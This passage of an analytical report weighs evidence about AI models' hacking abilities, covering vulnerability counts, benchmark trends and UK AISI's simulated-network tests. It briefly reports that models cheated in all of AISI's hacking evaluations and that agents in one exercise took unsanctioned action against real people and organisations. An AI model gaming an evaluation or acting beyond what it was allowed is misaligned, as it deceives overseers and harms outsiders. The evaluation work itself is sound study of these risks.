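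The firms have rated 1,411 findings on the ledger high or critical, including 189 critical. The estimate of "thousands" of serious flaws in open-source software is therefore plausible, and reviewers have partly confirmed it. The projection of over a thousand critical flaws is much further from being confirmed. Anthropic also reported in May that its Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but outsiders can't check most of that code.

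Some partners have published their own results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found with Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Epoch AI warns against treating the partners as neutral, since Anthropic gave them free use of the model.

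Epoch AI also counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 well-known organisations disclosed each month. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. The rise is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search for vulnerabilities. A sharp rise in spending could have produced many of the same discoveries with an older model.

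The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, got a very different result. Several AI tools had already searched curl's code before the maintainers tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the model found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Five reports are too few for a reliable rate, but the formula does predict lower precision for code with few flaws left. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than the earlier tools had.

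### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, a company that sells AI software for finding and fixing security flaws, tested whether other models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had presented. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the experiment. Fort took the faulty function from FreeBSD, added some background about where its data came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess its security. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model got a single request and no tools.

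All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on what happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. One model explained it completely, another in part, and a third, which had given one of the better answers on FreeBSD, declared the code robust. Fort concluded that skill at security tasks is "jagged", with no single model best at all of them, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

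AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system, built on other companies' models. But it published the full transcripts, so readers can judge the answers themselves.

Commenters under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that the test was too easy. One wrote that Mythos Preview had to find a needle in a haystack, while the small models had to tell a needle from a single straw. Fort had also given hints, such as asking a model to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching without help.

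A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected version in 12 of 18. If the models wrongly flagged sound functions at that rate in ordinary code with one flaw per 1,000 functions, a reviewer would have to read about 670 reports to find each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a newly repaired function looks much like a faulty one.

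Only GPT-OSS-120b, the model that had explained the OpenBSD flaw, got all six of its runs right. A model that raises false alarms half the time would still pass all three runs on the corrected code one time in eight. Fort took the false alarms as support for his view that a good system has to catch the model's errors. They also make the small models' perfect score on the faulty code much weaker evidence of skill than it seemed, since a program that calls everything faulty would score the same.

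AISLE answered the objection about isolated code with a second experiment. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that runs cheap models over a whole codebase. He ran it on the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels (the core of each operating system). *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent attempt to repeat the work, reports that Fort's scanner found the FreeBSD flaw again with GPT-5.4-nano for under $100. The repeat attempt used two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though the author revised that reading after another run.

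This reply matches what Anthropic did much more closely. But an experimenter searching for a known flaw can recognise the correct report among any number of false ones. Someone looking for new flaws has to check every report, and paying people to do that could easily cost more than $100.

The OpenBSD flaw remains the better test of whether Mythos Preview was needed. The Decoder reported that when Vidoc also tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced this flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. At least one earlier model could therefore recognise the most subtle of the published examples under Vidoc's conditions.

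AISLE has also found new flaws in the same software. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* attributes three to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, using Claude, and three to AISLE. Nobody had marked the code as faulty beforehand, so the objection about isolated code doesn't apply. Six flaws are a small sample, though, and the comparison leaves out how much each side spent and how many false reports its staff had to reject. AISLE's success also depends on its security experts, not just its models. The findings are reasonable evidence that a skilled team could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview.

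### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Fort accepted that building difficult exploits might require a model like Mythos Preview. His small models could discuss how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but none arrived at the technique that Mythos Preview had devised. He did not test whether their alternatives worked.

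Anthropic's own comparisons show a much larger gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. In the most severe grade, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Opus 4.6 produced no crashes and Mythos Preview produced ten.

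The difference was larger still on Firefox. Anthropic asked both models to turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found into working exploits. Over several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so not all of these exploits would have worked against an ordinary user. But both models started from the same flaws, so the result doesn't depend on how well each could find them. By late May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described exploit development as Mythos Preview's "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding the model back.

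### Seven months ahead of trend, or less than one

*How good is Mythos?*, a May essay on the blog Point Estimate, used only public scores to estimate how far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was. For general ability, it applied Epoch AI's method to benchmark scores in the system card and got an ECI of about 160.4, roughly one month ahead of the industry. A different choice of benchmarks gave 161.5, or two months ahead. Both results are close to Naam's converted score of 161 and don't use Anthropic's private index, although the benchmark scores still come from Anthropic.

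The essay estimated that the model was less than one month ahead in hacking. Epoch AI made a separate index of hacking ability in June and put the model about seven months ahead.

| | *How good is Mythos?* | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | UK AISI's tasks, Microsoft's CTI-REALM and CyberGym | About 15 benchmarks, including newer tests of exploit development |
| Method | A trend line for each test, then the median lead | One combined index with one trend line |
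| Lead of Mythos Preview | 0.75 months (90th percentile 2.6) | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| Lead of GPT-5.5 | 1.4 months (90th percentile 4.8) | 3 months (90% interval 1 to 5) |

The two analyses roughly agree about GPT-5.5, OpenAI's competing model, but disagree by a factor of nine about Mythos Preview. A general difference in method would probably have changed the results for both models, so most of the gap seems to come from the data on Mythos Preview.

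Part of the explanation is that testers had used two versions of the model. Microsoft and, at first, UK AISI tested an early version, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version in April. UK AISI later tested that version too, including on its simulated networks, but those results came too late for the essay.

The benchmarks also differ in what they measure. CTI-REALM tests defence by having a model write rules for detecting attacks. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of an old flaw, which is much less than a working exploit. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how far a model can take an attack, and Mythos Preview did far better on them than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's main concern was exploits, and the essay had little data on them, though an analyst interested in hacking in general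 could reasonably include all of these tests.

CyberGym was the essay's strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects the benchmark is nearly saturated, because unclear instructions make some tasks impossible to pass except by luck. This matters because the essay fitted its trend lines to the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a perfect model would score 100%, the gap between the two models is 0.09 on this scale. If, for example, faulty tasks limited a perfect model to 85%, dividing both scores by that limit would make the gap 0.54, six times larger. Epoch AI used a limit of 95%, which changes the gap very little, but thought this was probably too high.

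How the tests are combined could widen the difference further. Suppose six tests put a model 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 7 and 9 months ahead. The mean lead is 3 months but the median is only 0.75, because the median does not reflect large gains on a minority of tests. A combined index like Epoch AI's gives more influence to tests that can still separate strong models. Using the median probably did little harm here, because none of the hacking tests in the essay showed a large lead.

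Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for the April version's ability to write exploits, but it is less independent of Anthropic than it may appear. Epoch AI traces much of the improvement to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, a test based on financial programs. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym and created SCONE-Bench. The interval of 3 to 13 months is also wide, and it can't account for the possibility that other benchmarks would have given a different answer.

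Mythos Preview's higher price makes its lead less useful in practice. According to the essay, GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so a user with a fixed budget could run it four or five times as much. The extra use could make up for a small difference in skill, though probably not for the largest gaps in exploit development.

Neither estimate measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in source code, because Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this that the best models hadn't saturated. The closest test was Anthropic's private one on open-source projects, where Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. To measure the gain in finding flaws, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget, and have people check every report without knowing which model wrote it.

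## Tests by government institutes

Government testers can examine a model that the public can't use, if its developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on two versions of Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The results are the best public check on the model's hacking skill that doesn't rely on Anthropic's scores.

### What a tester gets from the developer

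The British government set up AISI in 2023. AISI doesn't approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let it test new models voluntarily, usually before release, and AISI shares its findings with them so that they can improve their safeguards.

AISI removes many of a model's public restrictions before testing. Developers give it a checkpoint, a copy saved at one stage of the model's development, which may not be the final version. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that did better. It allows a model at most 2.5 million tokens for each of the short tasks behind its trend estimates, and up to 100 million for each attempt on a simulated network.

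AISI publishes results in blog posts and papers. Its two posts on Mythos Preview give success rates, step counts and token limits but no transcripts. AISI did not state in either post whether Anthropic could ask for changes. Estimates can also reach the public late. AISI calculated one of its main trend figures in February 2026 and published it in May.

### The Last Ones

Many of AISI's hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests only a few skills, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from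 start to finish.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine groups, including exploring the network, stealing login details, moving from one machine to another and working out how unfamiliar programs work. The model operates a computer with standard hacking tools, and the software around it condenses the record of earlier work when it gets too long.

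The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The early version had never completed it and got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial part.

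The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company. It has no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

### How much ten attempts can show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance $p$ of completing the attack each time. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

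$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

This gives 7%. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, which is 65%.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

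The two versions of Mythos Preview together succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get 6 or more of those successes by chance 18% of the time. The result on this range alone therefore doesn't prove that the newer version is better, though its success on Cooling Tower makes that more likely.

Luck could also explain why the early version of Mythos Preview completed more full attacks than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good, the early version would get all three successes 11% of the time. The same calculation for the newer version's six successes gives 0.5%, so ten attempts are enough to show that the newer version is better than Opus 4.6.

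The average number of steps adds little here, although it uses more of the data. The early version completed 220 steps in ten attempts, 96 of them in its three complete attacks. Its other seven attempts averaged just under 18 steps, less than two steps above Opus 4.6's average. The standard deviation across the ten attempts is at least 6.9 steps. If Opus 4.6's attempts varied as much, the six-step gap between the two models' overall averages would be 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of 2.

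Counting only complete attacks can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model got each one right with probability $q$, it would complete the attack with probability $q^{32}$. A model that gets 90% of steps right would complete 3% of its attacks, one at 96% would complete 27%, and one at 98% would complete 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but in any long chain, small improvements on each step can produce a large increase in completed attacks.

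More attempts would narrow the intervals at a modest price. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token attempt cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos Preview costs five times as much, so 100 attempts would cost roughly $43,000. If 30 of them succeeded, the interval would narrow to 21–40%.

### Doubling times for hacking tasks

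AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon at 80% success, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months. A doubling time of $T$ months multiplies task length by $2^{12/T}$ each year, so the estimated growth rose from 2.8-fold a year to 5.9-fold.

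The new rate is 1.7 times the old one, but the two estimates cover overlapping periods, as METR's do, so this isn't a slope ratio. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, though part of it may come from a better estimate of the same months.

Leaving out any single model moves the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on any one of them. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons on software tasks, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

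Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored far above both of AISI's trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the 4.7-month trend when it came out in September 2025, that trend would have reached only about 40 minutes by April 2026. AISI's suite had six tasks of 8 hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

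AISI still said it was unclear whether the two results were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, and its caution was justified. Both models had reached the ceiling of the test, as the best models had on METR's tasks, so AISI could set almost no upper limit on their horizons. The lower limit is uncertain too. Solving six out of six tasks is statistically consistent with a true success rate of only 54% on tasks of that length, well under the 80% that AISI requires. AISI also had few human timings for those tasks. Most importantly, the two models came out within about a month of each other, so their results can't show whether horizons made a single lasting jump or the slope of the trend doubled.

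A fixed low token limit probably understates progress, because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate horizons. AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so its results, like METR's, depend on its rules for scoring suspicious attempts.

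These tests can't show why the models improved. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomous work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one model family. That is some evidence against a cause specific to Anthropic. But the scores could look the same if both companies had trained their models heavily on hacking tasks. A tester would need internal data of the kind METR later saw at Anthropic to tell the two explanations apart.

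### Zero Energy

By summer 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, so it was of little use for comparing the best models. AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that imitates a research company with three separately administered Windows networks, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route to the target. The model starts without login details and must recover the hash of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research network.

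AISI published the results in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt, compared with 42.6 hours and $429.

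Chance is a much smaller problem here than on The Last Ones. The 95% interval for the success rate starts at about 74% for 12 successes out of 12 and about 72% for 11 out of 11. But every attempt was on the same network, so repeating the test can't show how the models would do on other networks or cancel out a flaw in this one.

A mistake in the settings of Zero Energy's router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation, and no human or AI team responded to the attack. The network used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

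Other conditions held the models back. AISI turned the internet off for the test, so the models couldn't look anything up, after agents in an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls a floor for the models' abilities. The results may be a floor for skill and still overestimate how often the models would break into well-defended companies.

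The result made AISI more confident that progress had sped up. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Progress also exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute raised them throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. In May, AISI had been unsure whether there was a new trend. In December, it said that hacking ability had been improving faster since April and that it saw no evidence this would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

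A failed forecast is evidence of faster progress only if the test was as hard as the forecasters expected, and the router mistake made this one easier. The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy doesn't provide a new doubling time. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview. At 4.7 months per doubling, if a model could handle a 20-hour attack in April, its successor should be able to handle one of about 42 hours by September. Whether the Astra models beat that trend depends on how long Zero Energy would take a human expert.

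Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* interpreted the results to mean that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding routes of attack. That is plausible, but the models were tested on different ranges. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If AISI includes Mythos Preview and counts partial progress, it can measure the gain since April directly.

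### American testing and withheld models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is AISI's American counterpart. In April 2024, the US and UK agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share access to them. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, joined AISI in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026, the two institutes reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. None of these joint tests covered Mythos Preview.

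Later in 2026, cooperation between governments became less certain. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 after giving access to American testers but not to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time that AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

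On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the institute did not lose access altogether, but it may now need the US government's consent as well as the developer's to test a model.

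AISI fits its trend line to the most capable models at each date, so gaps in its access to models can distort the trend. If it can't test a model that would have set a new record, its measured frontier stays too low until it tests another model at least as capable, and steady progress can look like a pause followed by a jump.

A government can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so they offer a delayed substitute for closed ones. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. As long as the lag is shrinking, open-weight models are improving faster than the frontier, so their rate of progress would overstate the frontier's. AISI also cautioned that the shorter lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent gains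 of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

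## How former officials, security experts and regulators reached their judgments

Few of the officials and security experts who judged Mythos Preview in April 2026 had used it. AISI's first results came out about a week after the announcement, and the larger tests took months. People who had to make decisions in the meantime, such as whether to summon the banks, relied on what they could read and on how much they trusted Anthropic.

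### What former officials said

Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, was among the most alarmed. In *Former national cyber director*, Walden (2026) described a model that finds unknown flaws, builds exploits, chains them together and covers its tracks. As evidence, Walden cited Anthropic's own statements and the opinion of Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner. Walden wanted more investment in water systems, power distributors and small companies that can't afford to update their technology.

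Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, called Mythos Preview by far the best automated system ever for finding and exploiting flaws. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he cited the decades-old flaws that Anthropic had published and a simulated attack in the system card that would have taken a person 10 hours. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, had spoken to one of the original developers of some of the affected software, who was stunned into silence. Both thought basic defences, such as separating industrial networks from office networks, would still work.

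Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, relied on AISI's tests rather than Anthropic's. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, he compared the model to a striker who scores brilliantly against teams with no goalkeeper but hasn't faced a good one. He also said that AI's hacking abilities were accelerating even more than people had thought. The evidence available that week didn't establish this, because a result for one new model can show a jump but not a faster trend. AISI's estimate, published in May, that task lengths were doubling every 4.7 months is stronger evidence for his claim.

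Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had direct evidence because he was interim director of AISI. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, he stressed that the model had carried out a 32-step attack itself rather than just answering questions about hacking.

The table also lists Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official.

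| Person | Main claim | Evidence cited | Access to the model | Current position or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walden | The model exposes neglected infrastructure | Anthropic's and a partner's statements | None mentioned | President, Paladin Global Institute |
| Buchanan | Best automated hacking system so far | Published flaws, system card | None mentioned | Advises Anthropic |
| Sulmeyer | Offers attackers many new options | Published flaws, talk with a developer | None mentioned | Georgetown University |
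| Martin | Hacking ability is speeding up, but tests lacked defenders | AISI's tests | None mentioned | University of Oxford |
| Beaumont | The model can carry out a long attack alone | AISI's tests | Through AISI | Interim head of AISI |
| Easterly | CISA should coordinate the response | Anthropic's announcement | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Kaiser | Criminals already succeed without AI | Speed of ransomware attacks | None mentioned | Halcyon, a security company |

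Several of these judgments rely on the same source. If Walden, Buchanan and Sulmeyer all reason from Anthropic's documents, their agreement shows that experts find the documents convincing, but it doesn't provide three separate confirmations of the claims in them.

### Practitioners and sceptics

People who find and fix software flaws for a living were calmer. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, head of the software security company Semgrep, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought nothing known about its use in the field justified the reaction. An unnamed researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the flaws, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything.

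The same researcher also thought Mythos Preview found more flaws with a simpler prompt than earlier models did, which lowers the skill a user needs. Anthony Grieco, the security chief at Cisco, a Glasswing partner, said the model scans code much faster and helps experts reduce false alarms. He added that organisations need a lot of computing power and good supporting software to get the most out of it. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that barrier to fall quickly.

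Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, doubted that Claude Mythos Preview was much of a leap. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he pointed out that language models had been exploiting flaws for years. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Before Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500. The score on one security benchmark rose from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview, which Newport considered solid incremental progress.

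Newport's history is useful because many readers thought the skill was new. His use of the benchmark is weaker. The failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and a nearly saturated test leaves little room for a large gain to appear. The score matches the one for CyberGym, which doesn't test for working exploits and so couldn't have detected the improvement that Anthropic considered most important. Percentages from different tests also can't be compared, so GPT-4's 87% on another test doesn't show that it is better than Mythos Preview.

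A reader also found that Newport had counted one experiment twice. Newport listed the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE as separate witnesses that small models could find the same flaws, but the head of Hugging Face had been describing Fort's experiment. Sceptics can make the same mistake as people who treat three readers of one system card as three sources.

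The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) placed the real risk between the alarmed and the sceptical positions. That makes sense only if both sides are estimating the same quantity. Buchanan was mostly describing what the model can do and Kaiser how much harm would follow, so both could be right.

### Incentives and track record

*Is Anthropic’s Mythos a security reckoning, a clever marketing ploy*, published by CIISec, a British professional body for security workers, reported that many people saw the announcements as thinly veiled marketing. Anthropic could show off its model while looking more responsible than its competitors.

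An incentive to exaggerate makes a claim less informative, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a model as capable as it says. If the company would make the announcement 90% of the time with such a model and 30% of the time without one, the announcement triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, and raises the probability to 43%. If the company would make the announcement 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 20%, and the official should ignore the announcement and look for evidence that the company can't produce at will, such as fixes by outside programmers.

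The usual precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-2.

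Critics in 2019 also suspected that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. They were right to doubt that the model would cause serious harm in the short run, but OpenAI had described its abilities accurately, and it wrote better text than earlier models could. Someone who dismissed the whole announcement because OpenAI stood to gain from publicity would have missed a real advance.

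The argument from a developer's record fits GPT-2 better. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf" (Tangermann, *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*). He added that Anthropic would have a serious credibility problem if the threats didn't materialise. Sacks had an interest too, because the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic. Bruce Schneier also noted that similar warnings had come with earlier AI tools.

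One or two earlier warnings are a small sample. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a rate from few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the actual cases. After one warning without serious harm, it gives a one in three chance that the next is justified. After ten such warnings, the chance is one in twelve. The estimate depends on which warnings the critic counts and whether warnings from different companies are counted together.

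It's also hard to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. If nobody misuses a withheld model, it may have been harmless, or the precaution may have worked. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 probably did little to prevent misuse, because two researchers from Brown University published a model of the same size in August 2019 and no wave of misuse followed. With Mythos Preview, defenders have been fixing flaws while most attackers lack access, so a year without serious misuse would be weaker evidence that the model was harmless.

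A prediction about something people can count is a better test of a warning. *Mythos and National Power* contains one about whether, after six months, the Glasswing partners would have fixed around 10,000 serious flaws and made break-ins harder. Anthropic's public dashboard showed 629 fixes in open-source software by November. The total for partners' own software isn't public, and nobody has yet measured whether break-ins became harder.

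### Withholding a product

A company that refuses to sell its best model seems to be giving up money, which makes its warning more believable. Economists call this a costly signal. It is credible only if a bluffing company would lose more than it gained.

Suppose a company with an ordinary model could earn $500 million by selling it, or withhold it, calling it dangerous, and gain publicity worth $100 million. Bluffing would lose the company $400 million, so a company that withholds its model probably believes the model is dangerous. But if the model needs so many scarce chips that the company could earn only $50 million by selling it, bluffing would gain the company $50 million, and outsiders could infer very little from its decision to withhold.

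Anthropic's case lies between these two. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and Reuters reported in May that its computing demands limited who could use it. But Anthropic gave up general sales and committed $100 million in free credits and $4 million in donations, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if its prices include a profit. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so Anthropic could still earn some revenue while withholding the model from the public.

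OpenAI gave up much less by withholding GPT-2, since it was a research model and not a product. Even a large sacrifice shows only that a company believes its own warning. OpenAI could have been sincere in 2019 and still have overestimated the danger.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off as a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relayed a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was nevertheless using the model for hacking, with about six Anthropic staff working inside the agency. The agency has its own expert hackers, so it had reason to avoid a politically awkward supplier unless the model was useful. If accurate, the report is good evidence that the model was useful, but it doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

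### How attacks succeed

Kaiser told Reuters that adversaries had "gotten really good without AI". Some ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, took under an hour, and most threats didn't involve AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, compared the model to better lock cutters in a city where thefts would rise only slightly because many bikes have no lock.

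Suppose 90 of every 100 break-ins use stolen passwords or old flaws the victim never fixed, and 10 use new flaws. If AI triples the break-ins through new flaws, the total rises to 120, a 20% increase. This supports Albergotti's view of ordinary crime. The calculation applies less well to a bank or military network that has secured its passwords and fixed old flaws, because a new flaw may be the only way in and the damage could be much greater.

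Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Rob Joyce spent over 34 years at the NSA and once led its hacking unit, according to Aspen Digital's *Rob Joyce*, and he now advises World Wide Technology, a technology company. He described the stages of an attack in a 2016 talk. ChinaTalk's guests summarised them as studying the target, getting in, staying in, moving through the network and then achieving the attacker's goal. The guests thought AI might help most with staying hidden and least with the final stage. AISI's simulated networks covered several of these stages but had nobody looking for the intruder, which is why Martin brought up the goalkeeper.

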